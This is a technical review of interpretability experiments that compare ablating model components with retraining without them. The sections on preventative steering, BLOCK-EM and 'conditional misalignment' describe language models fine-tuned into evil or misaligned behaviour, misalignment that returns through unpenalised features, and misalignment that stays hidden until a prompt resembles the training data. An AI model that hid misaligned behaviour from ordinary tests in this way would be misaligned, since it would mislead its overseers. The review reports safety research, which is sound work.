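$D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one encourages it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model rates the correct sentence higher, so guessing would give 0.50. The last column is the average score on general language tasks after fine-tuning.

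| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | Grammar | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention during training clearly hurt the model's grammar. This is stronger evidence than an ablation would give that such attention helps a model learn grammar. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary, but the suppressed model's grammar score of 0.67 is well above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. The penalty also discourages heads from using the neighbouring words for any other purpose, so some of the damage may have little to do with syntax.

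Encouraging syntactic attention didn't improve grammar and made the model worse at everything else. A developer who knew only that suppressing it harms the model might have expected encouraging it to help. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, because the loss also dropped suddenly when they suppressed syntactic attention, early in training at around 6,000 steps. Suppressing it briefly seems to have let the model benefit from both strategies, though the advantage was small and stopped being significant in longer runs. When they stopped suppressing it during that early drop, the model ended up worse on every measure, and when they stopped much later, syntactic attention never rose sharply as it usually does. Predictions about such an intervention therefore need to specify when the intervention starts and stops.

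### Adding a trait so that the weights don't learn it

Preventative steering, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025 along with persona vectors, alters activations during fine-tuning. Researchers add a trait direction $v$ at some layer while the model trains on data that would teach the trait, then remove it when training ends:

$$\tilde h=h+\epsilon v$$

Adding a trait's vector $v$ to a model's activations during training can reduce the trait once the vector is removed. Suppose fitting the training answers requires an activation of 3 along $v$ and the model supplies 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own contribution to 3. If researchers add 2, the total is already right, so training doesn't change the weights and the model is still at 1 when the vector is removed. If they add 4, the total is too high and training lowers the model's own contribution to −1. Without the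 vector, the model then shows less of the trait than it did before training.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found evidence of this overshoot. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and had a language model grade how evil the new model was, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. A random vector of the same size as the strength-2 vector hardly lowered the score. After fine-tuning with steering at strength 2, the model's activations pointed less along the evil direction than they had before fine-tuning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made them point more along it.

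*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the usual explanation, that with the vector added, the model no longer needs to shift along that direction. This explains only weak steering. The loss on the evil answers was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75. At a strength of 2, it was higher than without steering, so the vector was adding more of the trait than fitting the data required. This excess can also explain why steering worked on a model that was already evil. After further training on evil answers, that model scored 61 points lower with steering than without it.

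Grant and colleagues then altered the gradient instead of the activations. During one pass over the data, they changed the part of the gradient along the evil direction at every layer.

| Training data | Gradient along the evil direction | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Evil answers | Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 |
| Evil answers | Removed | 89.6 |
| Ordinary answers | Unchanged | 0.0 |
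| Ordinary answers | Forced to strengthen the trait | 97.7 |

Pushing activations along the direction could prevent or create the trait, but removing the gradient's component along it made almost no difference. The models could evidently still learn the trait from the rest of the gradient, so a direction can strongly influence a trait without being the only way to learn it. Pushing activations was also a crude intervention, and continuing it beyond one pass made the models incoherent.

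The gradient could be used to predict some results before fine-tuning. With the evil vector added, the gradient pointed away from both evil and sycophancy, and steering with that vector during fine-tuning reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. With the sycophancy vector added, the gradient still pointed towards evil, and the evil score was 81.4 after fine-tuning. The same measurement also suggested that steering would reduce hallucination, but the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

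### What else the steering changes

Steering can also stop the model from learning things the developer wants it to learn. When Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil answers in capitals, a steering strength of 2 cut the share of capitals in the new model's answers from 99% to 51%. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which made it hallucinate more. Enough preventative steering to undo the increase lowered its accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead lowered accuracy to 37%. The difference probably arises because the weights can adapt to the vector during training but not afterwards.

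Chen and Arditi found little effect on a test of general knowledge, but Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, showed that such a test misses other changes. They steered three models against hallucination while fine-tuning them on hallucinated answers. Steering changed refusal far more than hallucination, its intended target. Even at the highest strength, the models scored at least 70% for hallucination, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22%, from 72% to 4% and from 91% to 6%.

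The side effect was welcome here, and much of it may have come from reversing damage, since the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal. Steering one model against sycophancy had the opposite effect on the same benchmark, raising the share of successful requests from 8% to 12%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences like this one may be noise.

### Removing a direction, and training around the gap

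Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions during fine-tuning. If the columns of $V$ are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the altered activation is

$$\tilde h=h-VV^\top h$$

Later layers can't use anything that lay along these directions, and the gradient flowing back through the projection has no component along them. Strengthening the concept there would not reduce the loss, so training does not directly encourage this. Grant and colleagues' experiment with the removed gradient is a reason for caution, but it did not test this method because they left the direction in the activations.

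The effect of blocking features during fine-tuning can depend on which concepts they represent. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers did this to a clinical language model. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested how long a block lasts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on bad advice in one narrow area, which caused emergent misalignment. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found 20 features that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in the misaligned model. They then trained the original model again, penalising it whenever one of these features moved further in the misaligned direction than in the original.

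After one pass over the data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six areas of advice. The models still gave the bad advice they were trained to give nearly as often, and incoherent answers rose by under 3 percentage points. Features found with financial advice worked for the other areas too, but penalising random features didn't work. The features' effects in finished models therefore helped predict the result of a new training run.

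With more passes over the same data, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how:

1. They froze all the layers after the penalised one. Misalignment still returned, so those layers did not need to adapt.
2. They patched the original model's activations into the penalised layer as the new model wrote its answers. This removed the misalignment, so the signal was still passing through that layer.
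3. They searched the layer again and found new features that could control misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

The model had most likely learned to carry the same signal in features that the penalty didn't cover.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe three ways training can get around such a constraint. The concept can move to another direction, disappear from the constrained layer, or remain there in a form that no single direction captures. For an example of the third, suppose two activations are both 1 or both −1 when the concept is present, and have opposite signs when it is absent. Each activation averages zero in either case, so a linear probe can't detect the concept, but their product is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Fel and colleagues found that projecting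 a concept out could leave information of this kind behind in image models, though in most of their settings a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept.

An edit to the weights can fail in a similar way. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed a direction from the weights of five models to suppress a behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data in which about 0.1% of the examples showed the behaviour. Much of it came back, although fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the edit. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that deliberately uses this tendency. It removes every known refusal direction during training so that the model forms a new, independent one.

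### From altered activations to altered data

If blocking a direction stops a model from acquiring a trait, that direction was important to how this training run would have taught it. The result doesn't identify which documents would have taught the trait, and it may not hold for other data that teaches the same trait. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that when researchers took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and ablated it in a model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment got worse, although both models came from the same base model.

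A block also leaves in place the examples that reward the trait, so training keeps pushing the model towards it by any route still open. Removing those examples removes that pressure, as in Rosser and Lee's mixture with risky financial advice, where deleting all of that advice eliminated the misalignment. So if a trait returns under a long-lasting block, that is no evidence that changing the data would fail.

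Successfully blocking a trait by altering activations does not show that filtering the training data would also work. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the training responses to show traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, then compared the two methods. Steering during preference training substantially reduced the traits, but filtering out the tokens that expressed them was less reliable when a trait was spread broadly across a response. Fel and colleagues studied a form of sycophancy that came from the overall pattern of a preference dataset, not from any single example. Changing only the data or the loss failed to prevent it, but penalising the model's reliance on an internal sycophancy direction reduced it without changing the data.

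Ordinary test questions may not reveal whether any of these methods has removed the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and Sztyber-Betley, 2026) describes models that seemed aligned until a prompt resembled their training data. Some had trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code, and gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. Others had trained with inoculation prompts, which ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it without being asked. Grant and colleagues found a hint of the same problem with preventative steering. Most of the evil that remained after training disappeared when they changed the system prompt, so a test using only the changed prompt would have overstated how well the method worked.

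## Does removing a component predict what a model trained without it would do?

Suppose a model predicts $y=x$ from two copies of $x$, each with a weight of 0.5. Setting one copy to zero halves every prediction, but a model trained without that copy can learn a weight of 1 on the other and still predict $y$ exactly.

Real inputs and components are rarely exact copies. If each input is $x$ plus its own random noise, where $x$ has variance 1 and the noise has variance $s^2$, the best weights are $1/(2+s^2)$ for each of two inputs and $1/(1+s^2)$ for one input alone. The table shows how much the mean squared error rises when one input is missing.

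| Noise variance | Rise after ablation | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.167 |

The rise after ablation is nearly the same in every row, but retraining reverses all of it in the first row and only a quarter of it in the last. The result of retraining depends on how well the remaining input can replace the missing one, which ablation doesn't measure.

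If training always found the best weights, a model trained without a component would do no worse than one that had the component ablated after training, at least on its training data. Least squares finds the best weights, but neural network training may not, so ablation can underestimate how much worse a model trained without the component would do. As an invented example, suppose each attention head has a 30% chance of starting from random weights that let it learn some useful role. In a layer with eight heads, there is a 94% chance that at least one learns it, and a researcher could then delete the others without hurting performance. A model trained with a single head would learn the role only 30% of the time, because it lacks the extra chances that the other heads provided during training.

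### Blocks that a new network can replace

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared deleting blocks from trained networks with training new networks without them. The networks label every position in a genome, and the deleted blocks let them use information from more distant positions. On simulated genomes, deletion lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, but the new networks were only 4.2 points less accurate than the full ones. Deletion therefore overstated the loss from training without the blocks 8.3-fold. On real human genomes, the two losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a 16-fold difference.

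Tian traced the difference to the normalisation layers. These rescale the activation $x_t$ at position $t$ using a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z_t=\gamma\,\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. If a layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ along the whole sequence, it gives every position a rough summary of that sequence. The labels in this task come in long runs, so the summary is often enough to get them right. Deleting a block also deletes its normalisation layers, and the remaining weights still expect them. A network trained without the block learns to get the summary from the layers it has.

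To test this, Tian changed only the type of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Summarises the sequence when the model runs | Cost by ablation (points) | Cost by retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| Per position | No | 43.7 | 37.4 |
| Batch | No | 46.6 | 36.9 |
| Instance | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| Group | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 |

Ablating the blocks reduced performance by about the same amount in every row, as it did for the noisy inputs. Nobody could have predicted from those drops which networks would still perform well when retrained without the blocks.

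Ablation also exaggerated how much the need for long-range blocks grows with task difficulty. When Tian removed only the blocks with the longest reach, the model kept 0.79 of its above-chance accuracy on the easiest version of the task and 0.28 on the hardest. After retraining without those blocks, the share fell only from 0.97 to 0.90.

This route through normalisation matters much less when labels change often, and it is absent when transformers normalise each position separately, as they usually do. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that later components in language models adjust to an ablation and preserve part of the behaviour, so ablation can instead make a component look less important than it is. One therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the error is always in the same direction.

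### Heads that matter during learning

Two studies from 2019 found that trained transformers have many attention heads that contribute little to their performance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed the heads of a translation model one at a time and measured the effect in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing a head changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and for half of those 8 the score improved. But when Michel and colleagues removed many heads together, they could delete only about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, before performance fell sharply.

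They also repeated the deletions at different stages of training a smaller model. In the first two passes over the data, performance fell steadily with each deletion, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could delete up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score. A head that is useless at the end of training may have been useful early on, but they did not test this by training models without those heads.

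In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) compared removing attention heads from a trained translation model with training a model without them. To remove heads, they multiplied each head's output by a gate, then trained the finished model further with a penalty on the number of open gates. This removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. The heads that remained longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject.

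They then pruned heads from all three types of attention in an English–Russian model with 144 heads, and trained models from random weights with the same layout of heads as the pruned models. The full model scored 29.6.

| Heads remaining | BLEU, pruned from the full model | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

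Removing 118 heads after training lowered BLEU by 0.7, while training without them from the start lowered it by 1.2. Voita and colleagues suggest that when a model starts with few heads, those heads are less likely to learn important roles, which is similar to the invented example with eight heads.

The difference is small, and the pruned models had also trained for longer in total. The pruning also wasn't a pure ablation, because the remaining weights kept changing. As pruning removed heads, some of the remaining heads that had tracked word positions began to track grammar as well. Tian cites work by Liu and colleagues on other networks, which found that pruned architectures trained from scratch could match the pruned and fine-tuned originals. So some networks learn better with parts they won't need later, but not all do.

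Theory may explain why there are so many spare heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model of attention with a modified softmax, one can prune all but about one head per hidden feature of the data. This predicts how many heads a trained model can lose, but not whether a model trained from the start with about one head per feature would learn those features.

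### Removing inputs and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the results of ablation and retraining can differ for image classifiers. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop came from testing the original network on a kind of image it had never seen, rather than from the missing information.

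The ROAR (remove and retrain) test masks the top-ranked pixels throughout the dataset before training. The experiments covered three datasets, with five networks trained for each setting. Without retraining, three common methods, including integrated gradients, seemed to identify important pixels, because removing those pixels quickly lowered accuracy. After retraining, removing them lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an attribution, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random selection.

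Removing features from a trained model can be a poor guide to how a model trained without them would perform. Hooker and colleagues showed this on a constructed dataset with 16 features, all of which share some noise but only 4 of which carry information about the answer. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. The original model, which was not retrained, got worse almost immediately, probably because it had used those features to cancel the shared noise. Retrained models did not get worse until informative features were removed, since they could cancel the noise with the features that remained.

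ROAR directly tests the prediction that a model trained without the top-ranked inputs would do badly. An attribution method could score badly on this test because other pixels can carry the same information, or because the positions of the removed pixels reveal the answer. The removed pixels are all replaced with the same colour, so the new network can see where they were, and together they might trace the outline of a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of how good the attribution is, and advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

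### Giving a one-layer model what it lacks

Researchers can use an explanation of what a component does to design a more informative experiment than removing that component. They can train a model whose architecture provides the same function in another way, which should change what the model learns if the explanation is right.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared one-layer transformers with deeper ones to test the hypothesis that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer transformer cannot form one. One-layer models also do not show the sudden improvement in in-context learning that deeper models show early in training. After that improvement, the deeper models' loss is about 0.4 lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

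One-layer models might lack the improvement for some other reason, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to supply the missing step. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. In the altered models, each head $h$ mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$\tilde k_j^h=\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

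The model learns $\alpha^h$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. If "Anne Smith" appears in a text, the key at "Smith" now contains part of the key for "Anne". When "Anne" appears again, a head whose query matches the key for "Anne" can attend to "Smith" without relying on an earlier layer.

If the hypothesis is right, one-layer models with mixed keys should show the sudden improvement, and deeper models might show it sooner. Olsson and colleagues trained these models and observed both effects. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a general gain in performance would be, because the hypothesis also implied which models would change and when. But mixed keys could help any computation that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms may contribute.

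For induction heads, the ablation results matched the training runs. In small models without MLPs, removing these heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning, and ordinary one-layer models, which can't form them, never showed a sudden improvement in it. The results probably matched because models this small have no other good way to learn from context.

### Tracing a gap between architectures

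*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) investigates why language models built with gated convolutions predict text less well than those built with attention. Gated convolutions take less compute than attention. They combine each token with earlier ones using filters that are the same for every text, whereas attention weights earlier tokens according to what the text contains. The paper found the difference in performance across 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

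On average, 82% of the gap came from 6.4% of the tokens. These tokens completed a pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as an unusual surname after its first name. On these recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a convolutional model 20 times its size.

This was surprising because gated convolutions had perfectly solved an existing synthetic test of recall. That test required recalling only one item per sequence, but real text often requires recalling several, at distances that vary from one text to the next. A convolution's fixed filter has to cover all those distances in advance. Arora and colleagues built a harder test with many queries. In two-layer models, attention with the same small width solved it at every sequence length they tried, while gated convolutions needed more width for longer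 sequences.

If recall explains the gap, a convolutional model should need attention only where recall might be necessary. The researchers added attention to three layers of such a model and applied it only to tokens that had already occurred in the text. As a control, they applied it to random tokens instead. They also tried a version that learned which tokens to select and one that applied attention to every token. The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters.

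| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Convolution only | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| Convolution, attention on random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| Convolution, attention on repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| Convolution, attention on learned selection | 9.59 | 2.61 | 10.58 |
| Convolution, attention on all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

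Attention on repeated tokens closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens, while attention on random tokens closed none of it. This is good evidence for the explanation because both models had the same amount of added machinery. The evidence was less clear-cut in models of about 160 million parameters, where attention on random tokens closed roughly a third of the gap in loss on recall tokens.

The best model in the table, which had attention on all tokens in three layers, beat the ordinary transformer by 0.85 overall, but the two were almost equal on recall tokens. Its advantage came from the other tokens, so better recall can't be the reason, and this result is more informative about the design than about the explanation.

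### Four numbers a finished model can't lose

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations that a middle layer produces for a short text. Setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear lowered the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37% and made its perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing.

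Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations serve as constants. The activations occur mainly at the first token and draw attention to it, a pattern called an attention sink, which adds a nearly constant amount to the heads' outputs. If models develop massive activations to produce this constant, a model that has one built in shouldn't need them. Sun and colleagues therefore gave each head an extra learned key and value, the same for every text. With $a_i$ for the attention on token $i$, $v_i$ for that token's value, and $a'$ and $v'$ for the extra position, the head's output is

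$$\sum_i a_i v_i+a'v',\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_i a_i+a'=1$$

GPT-2 trained with a substitute for massive activations from the start never developed them and performed as well as the ordinary version, even though zeroing just four of these activations had made them look indispensable.

The training run confirms the prediction and shows that built-in constants can replace massive activations. It is weaker evidence that models develop massive activations *in order to* have constants, because quite different changes to attention also prevent these activations.

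One such change is a gate. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something, and the first token may be a harmless choice. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's activations $X$:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

Here $W$ is learned and $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1. A gate near zero suppresses the head's output, wherever the head attends. Qiu and colleagues trained over 30 variants of models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters, on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. With the gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. For the larger model, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, compared with 5.953 when they used the same number of extra parameters to add more heads.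 A version with a single gate value per head added only 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792, so the improvement hardly depends on the number of parameters added.

These numbers clearly support the design, but they don't show that models improve *because* the sink disappears. Qiu and colleagues credit the added non-linearity and the many gate values close to zero. Gating the values before attention combines them gave about three-quarters of the improvement in perplexity. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a test in which a gate in that position left 29.7% of attention on the first token. So most of the benefit seems possible even with a substantial sink.

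*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (March 2026) tested more directly why sinks form by comparing models with different kinds of gate. Gates that responded to the current activations eliminated sinks, but gates with fixed values, or values that depended only on a token's position or identity, did not. This difference supports the view that a model without a context-dependent gate uses sinks to switch a head off when the context calls for it.

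This may also explain a result that seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that eliminating sinks made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. A gated model doesn't need sinks because the gate serves the same function, but removing sinks from a model without a gate leaves nothing to serve that function.

### Opposite directions of cause

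Experiments on trained models suggest that massive activations produce attention sinks. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed a single activation of the first token at the input to an early MLP in LLaMA-3.2-1B. When that activation was low enough, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%.

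Several training runs contradict the prediction that models trained without massive activations have weaker attention sinks. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) trained a model with a modified attention mask and got stronger sinks than usual with much smaller activations. In a small pilot from September 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks* found that a gate cut the largest activations from 74.9 to 36.2, while the attention on sinks fell by 17%, which was within the variation between runs. According to *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, massive activations and sinks usually appear together because of where modern transformers place their normalisation layers. Models trained without normalisation at the start of each layer can have one without the other.

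*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) proposes that attention sinks help create massive activations during training. When many later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients all flow back through its value. Earlier work suggests that this concentrated gradient makes massive activations grow. A gate scales down each later token's share of the gradient, even if the attention stays the same, which could explain why gates reduce massive activations more reliably than they reduce sinks. Massive activations could then sustain the sink in a finished model even though the sink had helped to create them.

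## What evidence is enough to act on an attribution in a full training run?

A developer can rarely afford to train a full-size language model twice to check an attribution. They usually have to decide from less expensive evidence, such as influence scores, a property that the top-scoring documents seem to share, or a trial on a small model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, separates five questions that such evidence might answer.

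| Question | Evidence that answers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour measure and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in a later run |
| What property explains the contribution? | Reading the documents and comparing rival explanations, such as subject, source and shared wording | Whether the model really depended on that property |
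| Does the relation predict unseen outcomes? | Predictions checked on evidence that played no part in making them | Whether changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
| Does the data change help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures its side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape computation? | A separately tested account linking the data, the model's representations and its behaviour | Which data would be best for the next run |

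The third row is easy to misread. Suppose documents with a warm tone have high influence scores for validating feelings, and a researcher correctly predicts that warm documents in a new dataset will also score highly. This shows that the pattern in the scores is stable, but if the scores are a poor guide to what retraining would do, so is the researcher's prediction.

A developer doesn't have to answer the questions in order. Luo and colleagues changed how often models abstained by rewriting examples chosen using influence scores, although the same scores had failed to predict the effects of deletion. And even a developer who fully understood how repetitive text produces induction heads wouldn't know from that how much of it to include.

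Matlin and colleagues apply the table to IF-Guide, in which Coalson and colleagues penalised 2% of tokens to reduce toxicity. That experiment answers the fourth question for one collection of web text. When Coalson and colleagues trained larger models, they reused the tokens they had selected from that collection with the smallest model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the selected tokens share a property that would identify harmful text elsewhere. A simple classifier might also have worked as well, if the comparison included the compute spent on influence scores.

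### Past contribution and future value

The data that contributed most to a skill may be the least useful data to add. Suppose a model's score on some skill is $\sqrt{A}+\sqrt{B}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of training documents from two sources, and the model has trained on 100 documents from the first source and one from the second. The first source contributed 10 to the score and the second contributed 1. But one more document from the first source would add only 0.05, while one more from the second would add 0.41.

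The opposite can happen too. Documents that contributed almost nothing early in training may become useful once the model has learned what it needs to understand them. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a data change $a$ as

$$\Delta_f(a\mid\theta_t,w,B_t)$$

This is the change in the behaviour measure $f$, given the current parameters $\theta_t$, the current data mixture $w$ and the remaining training budget $B_t$. An influence score computed at the end of one run applies to only one combination of these.

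Because of this, they think a ranking of documents is much less useful than an explanation of the ranking. A ranking applies to the run it came from, while a property such as "answers that work through a problem step by step" could guide the choice of new documents. They propose finding the property in one body of text, turning it into a classifier that needs no gradients, and testing the classifier on a separate body of text.

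The classifier should also have to beat simpler ways of choosing data at the same total cost. If $C_{\text{disc}}$ is the compute spent on finding the property and $C_{\text{train}}$ the compute for the training run, every competitor gets

$$C_{\text{total}}=C_{\text{disc}}+C_{\text{train}}$$

Attribution should be compared with other ways of selecting data at equal total compute, including the compute used for selection. A developer who selects data by perplexity, for example, could use the compute left over to train for longer or try more mixtures. If the comparison leaves this out, the developer might credit attribution with an improvement that extra training would have produced anyway. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if criteria derived from attribution don't outperform the alternatives under these conditions.

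Simpler methods can work better than EK-FAC. When Rosser and Lee planted risky financial advice in a dataset, a probe and a grading model were both better at finding it. The compute needed for the search matters less when a developer finds a property of the data with a small model and uses it in a run thousands of times larger, but then the property has to hold at the larger scale.

### Do small trials transfer?

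In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model, which had 760 million parameters, a low loss.

A model trained with 175 times less compute usually predicted the large model's losses well. The $R^2$ between the two models' losses was at least 0.97 on four test sets, 0.89 on the Pile, a broad collection of text, and 0.65 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. With 370 times less compute, the agreement became poor on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but stayed high on the others. The models differed less in size than in training compute. The large model had 13 times as many parameters as the first small model,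 which had 57 million, and 19 times as many as the second, which had 40 million.

Small models could predict the effect of a dataset even on tasks where their answers were no better than guessing. This is useful because a developer might otherwise dismiss a trial in which the small model can't do the task. However, the ten datasets were very different. Removing 1% of the documents from one dataset would make a much smaller difference, and a small model might well rank the original and reduced datasets wrongly.

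Khaddaj and colleagues also computed attribution scores with small image classifiers and used them to predict a large classifier's losses. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they used a model 1,000 times smaller. This only weakly supports acting on such scores, because scores computed with the large model itself also predicted its losses poorly.

*DataDecide* (2025), a larger collection of trial runs, covers 25 datasets and 14 model sizes up to a billion parameters. It reports that predicting the best dataset from small runs took much less compute for some benchmarks than for others. For SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, the best dataset was hard to predict at every scale. A successful trial on one measure therefore doesn't show that trials work for another.

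The settings of the small run matter too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of a dataset, one of which had gone through stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better for a small GPT-2 model. They explain this with a single training step of size $\eta$, which changes the validation loss by about

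$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^\top H\,\nabla\ell$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient on the training data and $H$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. Suppose the change is $-\eta+2\eta^2$ for dataset A and $-0.8\eta+0.5\eta^2$ for dataset B. At $\eta=0.1$, A lowers the loss by 0.08 and B by 0.075. At $\eta=0.2$, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so the order reverses.

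Developers normally tune the learning rate for the dataset they choose, so Wang and colleagues compared small runs with larger models tuned separately for each of 23 datasets. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models' results was below 0.75. Training the small models at much lower rates raised it above 0.92. Lower learning rates therefore make small runs a better trial, but the largest models had only a billion parameters, and the study measured losses and benchmark scores rather than habits like validating feelings.

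### When more compute reverses the effect

Developers usually train on a small, filtered part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because they expect low-quality text to make a model worse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the archive and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

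The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Both a larger model and longer training were necessary. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the five filtered versions, while models with 330 million or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of them.

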